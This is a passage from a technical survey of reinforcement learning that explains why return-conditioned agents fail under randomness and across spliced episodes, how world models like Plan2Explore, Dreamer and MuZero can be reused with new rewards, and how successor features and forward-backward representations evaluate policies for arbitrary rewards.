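The network may have gained little from using the return tokens, because past states and actions often reveal how skilled the recorded policy was, and one can guess the return from that. A written instruction likewise adds little information when the scene makes the task obvious. To explain why a longer history improves the Decision Transformer's play, Chen, Lu and colleagues similarly propose that it allows the network to identify which policy produced the actions.

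Tanaka and colleagues' alternative design puts the return tokens in a separate sequence and has two components. The first passes information from only the return tokens to the state and action tokens. The second rescales and shifts each state or action token by amounts calculated from the return token at the same step. It resembles the multiplication that Srivastava and colleagues used. In an ablation on four robot datasets, each component reduced the error on its own, and the two together reduced it most.

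Tanaka and colleagues measured the error at seven evenly spaced targets, from near the bottom of the returns in the data to near the top. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100, then averaged the absolute difference between target and result. The new design reduced this error by 44.6% on the simulated robots and 65.5% on Atari. The paper's tables support these figures, but its introduction gives reductions of 54.9% and 34.4%, which are close to the percentages of the error that remained.

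For comparison with the individual results, an agent that ignored the requested return and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6.

| Task and data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, varied skill | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Walker, varied skill | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Ant, varied skill | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| *Pong* | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Ant, one mediocre policy | 37.3 | 26.3 |
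| HalfCheetah, one mediocre policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |

The "varied skill" recordings come from an agent as it learned, so they include many levels of performance. Chen, Lu and colleagues' plots use the same robot recordings, and both papers report that the original design follows requests quite well for HalfCheetah and Walker, though they disagree about *Pong*. With recordings from one mediocre policy, the original design did worse on Ant and HalfCheetah than an agent that always scored 50. The new design hardly helped HalfCheetah there, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the very uneven spread of returns in the data. Even when a better architecture makes a network use the request, the network still needs examples of different returns to learn from.

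### Asking for luck

Even a network that follows its training data perfectly can choose badly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action always pays 6, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The recorded agent chose each of them half the time. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula for what the network learns, if it has unlimited data:

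*P*(action | return) = *P*(action) × *P*(return | action) / *P*(return)

If someone requests a return of 10, the probability of gambling is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, so the agent gambles every time. It earns 1 on average, when it could have earned 6.

A request for 6 fixes this example, because only the safe action ever gives a return of 6. But the user has to know in advance that 6 is the best average return available, which is one of the things reinforcement learning is supposed to find out. In other cases no request works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe two actions that each give a reward of either 1 or 0. Suppose the good action gives 1 with probability 0.9, but the recorded agent chose it only 10% of the time. The bad action gives 1 with probability 0.1, and the recorded agent chose it the other 90% of the time. The two actions are then equally common among the episodes with a return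 of 1, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. An agent asked for 1 therefore picks the good action half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking it would average 0.9. If asked for 0, the agent picks the good action only about 1% of the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the request:

shortfall ≤ *ε* × (1/*α* + 2) × *H*²

Here *H* is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and *ε* is the highest probability that an action doesn't have its usual result. The probability that a recorded episode earned the requested return is at least *α*, and the program has to update the request after each reward. If every action always has its usual result, *ε* is 0 and the agent earns the requested return, provided that return occurs in the data. In the gambling example, rescaled so that the largest payment is 1, *ε* is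 0.1, *α* is 0.05 and *H* is 1. The actual shortfall is 0.9, but the limit is 2.2, which is greater than any possible shortfall.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, trace the problem to the selection of episodes. Keeping only the episodes that earned 10 removes every losing gamble, so gambles always win in the remaining data. Schroecker and Isbell showed that hindsight relabelling distorts the dynamics in the same way. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome in advance would not help predict what the environment does next. A return of 10 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

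In a simplified version of the tile puzzle *2048*, where new tiles appear at random, Paster and colleagues increased the data from 250,000 steps to 5 million, and the agent that received a return request did not improve. They add that most standard benchmarks involve little or no chance, which has hidden the problem. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that relabelled episodes are not the best examples to follow when chance affects the outcome, but suggested that an agent can often recover from a surprise by reacting to the state it ends up in.

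As a repair, Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER, which has three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Its training penalises groupings that make the environment's next state easier to predict and rewards groupings that make the agent's actions easier to predict.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to imitate the episodes, with each one labelled by its group's average instead of its own return.

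In the gambling example, the gambles would ideally form one group with an average return of 1, and the safe choices another with an average return of 6. An agent asked for 6 would then take the safe action, and no episode would be labelled 10. In Paster and colleagues' own gambling task, the best average return rose from −0.02 to the maximum of 1. In *2048*, the best success rate rose from 57% to 81%, while Conservative Q-Learning, a strong method that learns values, reached 70%.

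ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and its results can vary with the grouping it learns. To make the requested return reliable, Paster and colleagues had to use that model to separate what the agent did from what its environment did, which imitating labelled episodes does not do.

### Goal-conditioned supervised learning

The same fault affects agents that imitate episodes labelled with a state. In *goal-conditioned supervised learning*, the agent tries to reach various goals, and the network learns to imitate the resulting episodes after hindsight relabelling, without learning a value function. The agent then repeats the process with new episodes.

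In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) treat the method as a special case of upside-down reinforcement learning and show that neither is guaranteed to find the best policy when outcomes are partly random. Their example has two states and lasts one step. The agent starts in state 0, and its goal is equally likely to be ending in state 0 or in state 1. One action is meant to keep the agent in state 0 and the other to move it to state 1, and each works with probability 0.6.

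Suppose the agent already has the best policy, which is to choose the action that matches the goal, and succeeds 60% of the time. Because the goals are equally common, its records contain both actions in equal numbers. Of the episodes that ended in state 1, 60% used the moving action and 40% used the staying action that went wrong. The retrained agent copies this mixture, so when its goal is state 1 it chooses correctly only 60% of the time. Its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and further rounds of training with more data keep it at that level.

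The relabelled data mix actions that the agent took for different goals. The probability of the outcome is meant to separate these actions by goal, but it does so fully only if each action always has the same result in a given situation. When results are partly random, the agent's behaviour for one goal depends partly on what it used to do for the other goals, although changing the goal input still changes the behaviour.

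### Joining parts of different episodes

Even when chance plays no part, a return request can fail if no single recorded episode earns that return from the agent's starting point. Suppose some episodes start at *A* and go either to a junction or to a dead end. The ones that reach the junction then turn away from the reward and earn 0. Other episodes start at *B*, pass through the same junction and earn 1. Together the recordings show how to get from *A* to the reward, but an agent placed at *A* and asked for a return of 1 has no complete example to imitate. A method that learns values would learn that the junction is worth 1, and so that it is worth stepping towards from *A*.

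Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a case like this to prove that return conditioning can't combine episodes in general, even with unlimited data. They then tested whether a neural network could do this by generalising, in a simulation where a point moves around a walled area. The RvS network succeeded when the recorded behaviour near the start already led in the right direction, but failed once they added recordings that went another way. The Decision Transformer failed in both cases, because its input includes the history of the episode and no recorded episode with that beginning had turned towards the goal.

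Another of their experiments kept the recorded movements and changed only the reward. In the recordings, the point wandered at random, drifting away from a target in the centre. When the reward rose steadily as the point got closer to the target, agents trained on return requests did well. When the reward was 1 at the target but −1 for each step in a ring around it, the agents never learned to achieve a positive return. Almost any path that reached the target had spent more time in the ring than at the target, so its total was negative. The recordings contained the same information about how to move in both cases, but return conditioning could use it only if whole episodes had high totals. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that such episodes can become exponentially rare as episodes get longer. In their example, the number of recordings required grows as 10 to the power *H*/2, where *H*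 is the number of steps in an episode, so 20-step episodes require ten billion recordings.

Most proposed fixes restore something that return conditioning left out. Tanaka and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that several groups have added value functions to the Decision Transformer, and another adjusts how much history it uses. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) uses a model-based form of return conditioning to join episodes. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) continues work on the problem.

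### What a number can specify

Even when an agent obtains the requested return, that return specifies little about what the agent should do. Suppose an agent in the nine-square grid learned from episodes in which only reaching square 6 earned a reward, and that reward was 1. A request for 1 sends it to square 6, while a request for 0 makes it imitate episodes that ended elsewhere. No requested return specifies square 4, so to send the agent there, someone would have to relabel every episode with a new reward and retrain the network.

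At best, changing the requested return can reverse an agent's objective. In the board game Connect Four, Paster and colleagues could make a single ESPER agent win or lose almost every game by changing its target return. But winning and losing are two ends of one scale, which the designers fixed before training. The requested return also does not specify how the agent should earn it. If several behaviours earn the same return, the agent reproduces whatever mixture of them is in the recordings.

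A target state specifies more than a requested return does. Emmons and colleagues gave their network a location to reach in AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, and it outperformed all the value-based methods they tried. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave the same kind of network a desired return in AntMaze, the value-based methods did far better than the network. The comparison is rough because the experiments also differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect, since a location indicates which way to go and a return of 1 indicates only that the episode should succeed.

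Requesting a return is useful because the user doesn't need to know how the reward is defined. Emmons and colleagues point out that choosing a location in AntMaze assumes the user knows what the reward is for, whereas a return can be read off the recordings. This also makes a requested return a weak form of goal input, because it sets only how much of a fixed reward the agent should collect. The reward defines what the agent is trying to achieve, and it is built into the training data and can't be replaced through the input.

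## Can a learned world model be reused with a new reward?

A model-based reinforcement learning agent learns to predict where its actions lead and, separately, how much reward it will receive, and it combines the two predictions to choose what to do. Someone could replace the reward predictor and keep what the agent has learned about its environment. This is impossible for an agent that represents reward only as a return it is asked to achieve.

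### The parts of a model-based agent

Most of these agents have four parts:

1. An *encoder* compresses the agent's observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the *latent state*.
2. The *latent dynamics* predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. The *reward head*, a small output network, predicts the reward from the latent state.
4. A planner or a trained policy uses these predictions to choose actions.

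A planner tries out many short sequences of actions inside the model. It scores a sequence of *H* actions by adding up the predicted rewards, *r*₁ to *r*_H, and an estimate of what comes afterwards:

score = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + … + *γ*ᴴ⁻¹*r*_H + *γ*ᴴ × *V*(final latent state)

The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Alternatively, it can train a policy and a value function on episodes generated by the model, so that it doesn't need to search when it acts.

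In the nine-square grid, moving the goal from square 6 to square 4 affects the parts differently.

| Part | What it contains | After the goal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Which square the agent is on | Keep |
| Latent dynamics | The 36 outcomes | Keep |
| Reward head | A reward of 1 for reaching square 6 | Replace |
| Planning procedure | How to generate and score sequences | Keep |
| Value function | The discounted distance to square 6 | Relearn |
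| Policy | The best move towards square 6 | Relearn |

A planner that keeps the old value function can fail to reach a new goal even with the right reward head. Suppose the agent is on square 3, three moves from its new goal, square 4, and plans two moves ahead. No two-move sequence earns the new reward, so the scores depend entirely on the old value function. That function is highest, at 1, on squares 3 and 9, which are each one move from the old goal, square 6, so the agent stays near square 6. If it planned three moves ahead, it would find square 4 without a value function.

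Relearning the policy and value function takes computing time but no new experience, because the agent can practise inside the model. (Successor features are an attempt to avoid even this retraining.)

### Exploring before there is a reward

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of reuse directly in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Their agent, Plan2Explore, explores without any task reward and receives a reward function only afterwards.

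While it explores, the agent seeks situations that its model can't yet predict. Five small networks each predict the encoder's output for the next image from the current latent state and action. They start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they disagree about situations that the data don't cover. The agent's temporary reward is the variance of their predictions:

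novelty(*s*, *a*) = 1/(*K* − 1) × the sum over *k* of (*μ*ₖ(*s*, *a*) − *μ̄*(*s*, *a*))²

Here *K* is 5, *μ*ₖ is the prediction of network *k* and *μ̄* is their average. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors could watch coin tosses forever, because the errors never go away. With enough data, the five networks all predict the average outcome of the toss, so their disagreement disappears and an agent rewarded for disagreement moves on. The agent can also calculate the disagreement for imagined situations, so it can plan a route to somewhere new.

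After exploration ends, the researchers supply a reward function, and the program uses it to label the stored experience. A new reward head learns from those labels, and a new policy and value function train on imagined episodes. Sekar and colleagues call the result zero-shot because the agent has no further contact with the environment. The agent still trains on the new task, however, so this is a weaker result than following a new goal input without further training.

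After 3.5 million steps of exploration, the agent was tested on 20 simulated control tasks with only camera images as input. The comparison was Dreamer, a model-based agent that received the task's reward throughout training. The highest possible score is 1,000.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Random exploration | Dreamer, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, hopping | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Cheetah, running | 784 | 1 | 889 |
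| Walker, standing | 331 | 302 | 656 |
| Quadruped, walking | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 342 | 695 |

Sekar and colleagues describe Plan2Explore as almost matching Dreamer. This is accurate for the cheetah, but on the quadruped, the agent had learned hardly anything it could use for walking.

In a second experiment, the agent explored for a million steps and then practiced the task for 150,000 steps with the reward available. It averaged 644 on eight tasks, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps. The zero-shot agents had averaged 637 on the same tasks after about three times as much experience. A small amount of data from the task therefore seems to help about as much as a much larger amount of general exploration.

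Sekar and colleagues also tested whether a model learned for one reward could be reused for another. They trained Dreamer to make the cheetah run forward, then used the data it had collected to train policies for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Dreamer did about as badly on all three as an agent that had explored at random, whereas Plan2Explore did well on all of them. Both agents had the same kind of world model and a separate reward head, but only Plan2Explore had collected data on more than running forward, so a replaceable reward head isn't enough to make a model reusable.

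### What it costs to be ready for every reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much experience an agent needs before it can handle any reward function it might later receive. They assume an environment with *S* states and *A* actions, episodes of *H* steps, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Their method works as follows:

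1. For each state and each time step, the agent gives itself a temporary reward for being in that state at that time, and learns policies for getting there.
2. It chooses among these policies at random and records what happens.
3. It estimates the dynamics from the recorded episodes.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans using the estimated dynamics.

The agent thus prepares for every reward by practising every state as a goal. Ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes it needs is proportional to *S*²*AH*⁵/*ε*², where *ε* is how far the average return may fall short of the best possible. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better than *S*²*AH*²/*ε*². With a single reward known in advance, *SAH*²/*ε*² is enough, so preparing for every reward multiplies the necessary data by at least *S*, which is nine for the nine-square grid and a million for an environment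 with a million states.

The extra factor arises because a future reward could make any of the *S* states valuable, so the agent has to estimate the probability that each action leads to each state. For a single reward, it only needs to know how good each action's consequences are on average.

Preparing for a limited number of rewards takes much less data. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm that can handle *N* reward functions with data proportional to log *N*, a factor of only about 7 for a thousand rewards. The need for extra data also depends on treating every state as unrelated to the others. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) concludes that this need disappears in linear Markov decision processes, where known features of each state and action determine the rewards and dynamics through simple weighted sums. Neural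 world models also generalise between similar states, which may be why a few million steps were enough for Plan2Explore, but they have no such guarantee.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee allows the agent to ignore states it can hardly ever reach. If the best policy for reaching a state succeeds once in a million attempts, that state can't contribute much to the average return if rewards stay between 0 and 1. An agent trained this way could know almost nothing about a rare disaster, so it would be unprepared for a reward function that made avoiding the disaster overwhelmingly important.

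### Dreamer and its successors

The current Dreamer agents use the same basic design as Plan2Explore. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a version in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. With the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without recordings of human play or a series of easier training tasks.

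Each DreamerV3 agent learns one task, and its dynamics model does not take the task as an input. The world model learns both to reconstruct the agent's observations and to predict rewards, so the reward can influence what the latent state contains. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by preventing either reconstruction or reward prediction from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, which does not depend on the task. This suggests that the latent state would remain useful for a different reward. However, the agent still gathers its data while pursuing one reward, as the forward-running cheetah did.

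Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learns its dynamics before it has a reward. Its world model has 2 billion parameters and learns from 2,541 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play, in three stages:

1. The model learns to predict video from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions, with no reward or task.
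2. The researchers insert tokens that specify one of 20 tasks, and train a reward head and a policy head that use them. Video prediction continues alongside.
3. With the rest of the network frozen, the policy head and a new value head practise on imagined episodes.

Information flows from the rest of the network to the task tokens, but not back. The task can therefore change the predicted actions, rewards and values, but it affects the predicted future only through the actions. The separation isn't complete, because the task's losses also train the shared network in the second stage.

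As a further precaution, Hafner and colleagues did not train the dynamics on the half of the second-stage sequences that show a player completing one of the tasks. They wanted to avoid what they call optimistic generations. A model that learned mainly from successes would predict success too often. Schroecker and Isbell found the same distortion in hindsight relabelling.

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings, without playing the real game, and obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11%. Human players also tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and the model simulated their actions well enough for them to complete 14.

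The frozen network worked for 20 tasks, which is good evidence that one set of dynamics can support many goals. However, the reward head had examples of all 20 tasks, and losses from those tasks helped train the network before it was frozen. The experiments do not test adding a different kind of reward later, which would require labeling recordings with the new reward and retraining the output heads.

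### When the dynamics also receive the task

In *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), by contrast, every part of the multi-task agent, including the encoder and the dynamics, receives a list of numbers that identifies the task. These numbers are learned along with the rest of the network. The agent chooses actions with a planner that uses the score above, and a trained policy supplies some of the action sequences the planner tries.

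One agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 tasks across different robot bodies. The same movement command has different effects on different bodies, so it makes sense for the dynamics to depend on the task. But the list of numbers that identifies the task to the dynamics model also identifies the reward. If two tasks share a body and differ only in their goal, the design does not prevent the agent from predicting different consequences for the same action. By contrast, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) normally leaves the task out of the dynamics, on the assumption that once the action is known, the goal has no further effect on what happens.

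Switching TD-MPC2 between known tasks only requires changing the list of numbers that represents the task, but the agent cannot take a new reward function as input. For a new task, Hansen and colleagues propose fine-tuning the agent, starting with either the list for a similar task or random numbers.

Its successor, Newt (*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, 2025), takes a written instruction as its task description. It learns first from demonstrations and then from practice on all its tasks together. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt's benchmark as 200 tasks in ten domains, from robot manipulation to arcade games. An instruction is a more convenient goal input than a learned list of numbers because a person can write a new one. But the instruction is still an input to the world model, so changing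 it could change the predicted dynamics as well as the reward.

### Planning towards a goal image

Some world models have no reward head at all. The user provides an image of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a latent state *z*_g, and the planner looks for the actions that bring the predicted state closest to it:

choose *a*₁, …, *a*_H to minimise distance(*z*_H, *z*_g)

DINO-WM (Zhou et al., 2024) encodes images with DINOv2, a frozen, pretrained network, and learns dynamics from recorded behaviour without rewards. V-JEPA 2-AC (Meta, 2025) builds on a network pretrained on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, with no reward or task labels, and then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data.

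Neither system's dynamics model takes the goal as input, and neither system has a policy or value function specific to an old goal, so a new goal image is enough to redirect either one. Of these designs, they separate world and goal most cleanly, although, as with two-stream networks, the designers imposed the separation.

It also limits what the agent can do. An image can specify where a cup should be, but not that the robot should avoid spilling anything on the way. Similarity between latent states is also a poor substitute for a value function. Suppose the latent state in the nine-square grid were the agent's position. A planner that looked only one move ahead would never get from square 5 to square 6, because the wall blocks the direct move and every other move leads further from the goal, so it would stay where it was. For V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place tasks, the researchers had to supply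 intermediate goal images as well as the final one.

### MuZero's narrower model

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learns to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Like the other agents, it has an encoder, latent dynamics and a reward predictor. Unlike theirs, its training doesn't require the latent states to predict future observations. It only compares the model's predictions of reward, value and policy with their targets after each imagined action.

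Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020 as *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if for every policy *π* and function *v* in those sets

*r*_π + *γP*_π*v* = *r̃*_π + *γP̃*_π*v*

The left side uses the true average reward and dynamics under the policy, and the right side uses the model's. The model's reward and dynamics can differ from the true ones in any way that doesn't change this sum.

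Suppose the nine-square grid has a lamp that lights up when the agent steps on square 7. With the goal on square 6, the lamp never affects the reward, so a value-equivalent model can leave it out. If the agent is then rewarded for lighting the lamp, a new reward head can't learn to predict that reward from a latent state that omits the lamp. The encoder and dynamics would first have to learn to represent it.

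Such a model may be accurate only for familiar behaviour, even when the reward is unchanged. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al.) tested how well MuZero's model evaluates policies other than those that produced its training data. The model generalised poorly to unfamiliar policies, which limited how much the agent could improve by planning. MuZero's search still works because its trained policy directs it towards actions for which the model is more accurate. A new reward would usually require an unfamiliar policy, which the model would evaluate badly, and the trained policy would still direct the search towards the old objective.

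TD-MPC2 lies between MuZero and Dreamer because it learns to predict its own next latent state as well as rewards and values, but doesn't reconstruct observations. Zhu points out that an encoder could make latent prediction perfect but useless by giving every observation the same latent state. To predict rewards and values, TD-MPC2 has to retain the information they depend on, so training on 80 tasks should preserve more than training on one. Its training doesn't similarly require it to preserve details that are irrelevant to all of those tasks.

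### When reuse fails

A world model is unreliable in situations that its training data didn't cover. Hafner and colleagues found that a version of Dreamer 4 trained only on *Minecraft*'s ordinary landscape made poor predictions about the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks. They then trained the model on video of every region, but supplied the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. In the Nether and another region without action data, it achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that a full set of actions would have given, depending on the measure of image quality. Once the model had been trained on video of the new regions, what it had learned about the effects of actions transferred well to them.

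Other failures come from what the encoder discards. Reconstruction reduces this risk because, as *MuDreamer* (2024) notes, it forces all the information about the observations to pass through the latent state, but in practice the latent state has limited capacity. Hafner and colleagues observe that complex three-dimensional scenes contain many details that control doesn't need, whereas in some games a few pixels may decide the outcome. DreamerV3 therefore has to balance simplifying the latent state against keeping fine detail. Even Dreamer could miss a small lamp, because the lamp contributes little to the reconstruction error.

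Planning can also turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the agent in the grid learned its model while pursuing square 4, never tried to step right from square 5, and wrongly predicts that it can. The mistake is harmless until the goal changes to square 6. The planner then chooses the imaginary one-move route, worth 1, over the real three-move route, worth 0.81. Unless the agent learns from the result, it will keep walking into the wall. A planner searches for the highest predicted return, so it tends to choose routes whose return the model overestimates. Errors in the reward head can mislead it in the same way.

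The usual protection against a world model's errors is to keep the agent close to the behaviour in its data. In its final training stage, Dreamer 4 penalises the policy for moving too far from the one it learned by imitation. This makes the model's predictions more trustworthy, but it also limits the agent's ability to pursue a goal that nobody in the recordings pursued. If the new goal requires very different behaviour, relaxing the penalty exposes the planner to the model's errors, and the agent needs new experience to correct them.

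## Can one representation supply a policy for every reward?

An agent with a world model has to plan, or train a new policy, before it can pursue a new reward. It could skip this step if it had already learned the long-run results of its behaviour. Once an agent knows how often a policy will take it to each state, it can calculate that policy's value under any reward by multiplying each state's frequency by its reward and adding the results.

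Peter Dayan introduced this idea in 1993 as the *successor representation*, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state under a fixed policy. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor always steps right, and the episode ends at cell 5. From cell 1, its discounted visits are:

| Cell | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

If entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1, the policy is worth 0.81. If entering cell 3 gives 1 and entering cell 5 gives −1, it is worth 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. Neither calculation requires more learning. But the table covers only an agent that walks right. Under the second reward, the agent would do better by avoiding cell 5, and the table doesn't show how much better.

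### Features and weights

A list of visits to every state is impractical in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with *features*, which are numbers describing what happens at each step, such as whether the agent picks up an object. They assume that the reward at step *t* is a weighted sum of the features at that step, *r*ₜ = *φ*ₜ · *w*. The weights *w* set how much each feature is worth. The value of an action is then

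*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the average of (*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …)

= the average of (*φ*₁ · *w* + *γφ*₂ · *w* + *γ*²*φ*₃ · *w* + …)

= the average of (*φ*₁ + *γφ*₂ + *γ*²*φ*₃ + …) · *w*

= *ψ*(*s*, *a*) · *w*

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum. This leaves *ψ*(*s*, *a*), a list of *successor features*. Each is the discounted total of one feature that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. An agent can learn each total as an ordinary value function, with the feature in place of the reward, as Horde's demons did for their sensors. With one feature per state, the result is Dayan's successor representation.

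Suppose there are two features, apples and keys. On average, policy A collects 4 apples and 1 key, and policy B collects 1 apple and 3 keys.

| Weights (apples, keys) | Value of A, with features (4, 1) | Value of B, with features (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | 5 |

The weights act as a goal input. Changing them from (1, 0) to (−1, 2) makes B the better choice without changing the predictions about apples and keys. Barreto and colleagues compare this to an animal that finds food more desirable when hungry and water more desirable when thirsty.

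### Combining known policies

An agent with several known policies can do more than pick the best one. In *generalised policy improvement*, it checks at every step what each known policy would earn after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest figure:

choose the *a* that maximises the largest of *ψ*₁(*s*, *a*) · *w*, *ψ*₂(*s*, *a*) · *w*, …

With weights (1, 1) and no discounting, A has a value of 5 and B has a value of 4, so the agent starts out as A would. Suppose that once the agent has picked the four apples, A would collect one key and B would collect two. The agent then switches to B and finishes with 4 apples and 2 keys, for a total of 6, which is more than either policy gets alone.

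Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is worth at least as much as the best known policy, minus 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*) if the values are only accurate to within *ε*. This guarantee can be weak. With weights (−1, −1), the best course is to touch nothing and earn 0, but the theorem promises only −4, the value of B. A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights:

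shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − *γ*) × (*φ*_max × distance from *w* to the nearest trained weights + *ε*)

where *φ*_max is the largest size the features can have. If that is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the values are exact, then new weights at a distance of 0.1 from a trained task cost the agent at most 2. At a distance of 0.5 the limit is 10, which is all that a reward of 1 at every step would ever add up to. The guarantee is therefore useful only near tasks the agent has already solved. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends guarantees of this kind to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

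Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space of four rooms, where the agent collected objects of three types on its way to a goal. The agent faced 250 tasks of 20,000 steps each, and the value of each type of object changed from task to task. Its average return was more than twice that of a different method for reusing old policies, which did about twice as well as Q-learning. The agent kept learning during each task, though, so this experiment doesn't show what it could do with new weights alone.

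In their experiment with a simulated two-joint arm, the arm had 12 possible targets but practised reaching only four. As it practised, it also got better at reaching the other eight, for which it had learned no separate policy. This is a successful swap test on held-out goals, although the researchers had told the agent in advance what its future goals would depend on, because the features were the distances to all 12 targets.

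### Separating the task from the policy

A universal value function uses its goal input for two purposes: to determine which policy the agent follows and to score the results. Borsa and colleagues give each purpose its own input in their *universal successor features approximator*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*, *w*, *z*) = *ψ*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *w*

Here *w* scores the results, as before. The vector *z* specifies a policy by giving the weights for which it is best. If A is the best policy for collecting apples, setting *z* to (1, 0) and *w* to (−1, 2) gives A's value under the new task, −2. A single network learns *ψ* for all the policies, so it can estimate the successor features even of a policy the agent has never practised.

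For new weights, the agent can apply generalised policy improvement to any set of *z*. If the set contains only the new weights, the agent relies entirely on the network's estimate for an unfamiliar policy, as it would with a universal value function. If the set contains only training tasks, the estimates should be better, but perhaps none of those policies will suit the new task. The set can also include both. Borsa and colleagues' error bound has one term for each risk, so adding policies can help, but it can also hurt, because a single overestimated policy can lead the agent to choose a bad action. Their agent navigated a three-dimensional environment from first-person images, so the method is not restricted to small grids.

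### Learning the features from the environment

With successor features, whoever chooses the features also chooses which goals the agent can be given. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed *forward-backward representations* to avoid this choice. The method learns two networks, *F* and *B*, whose dot product approximates how often the agent will visit a state *s*′ in the long run if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows policy *z*:

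discounted visits to *s*′ ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*′) × *ρ*(*s*′)

where *ρ*(*s*′) is how common *s*′ is in the training data. *F* describes where a state leads, and *B* describes how to get to one. There are three stages:

1. The networks train on recorded steps and random task vectors *z*, with no rewards. For each *z*, they learn to make the predicted visits from one state consistent with those from the next.
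2. When someone supplies a reward function, the program multiplies each state's embedding by its reward and averages the results over the data: *z*_r = average of *r*(*s*)*B*(*s*).
3. The agent takes the action with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*_r) · *z*_r.

The value of an action under the new reward is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state multiplied by its reward. For the policy *z*, this sum is *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*_r. The last step works because, when *z* is set to *z*_r, this value is exactly what the policy maximises in step 3. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own value function is optimal, so if the factorisation is exact, the agent has the best policy for any reward.

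Task vectors can be added and subtracted like the rewards they represent. In the nine-square grid, the vector for reaching square 6 is *B*(6), up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the best policy. The vector *B*(6) − *B*(3) adds a penalty for visiting square 3. From square 5, the agent has two equally short routes to 6, up through 2 and 3 or down through 8 and 9, and given the new vector it should go down. A network trained only to reach single squares has no input that can express this goal.

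The values themselves can't be added in this way. An agent asked to reach the nearer of two targets should go to only one of them, so the value of doing this is not the sum of the values of reaching each. *F* can handle such cases because it also takes *z* as input, so the policy whose future it predicts changes with the reward.

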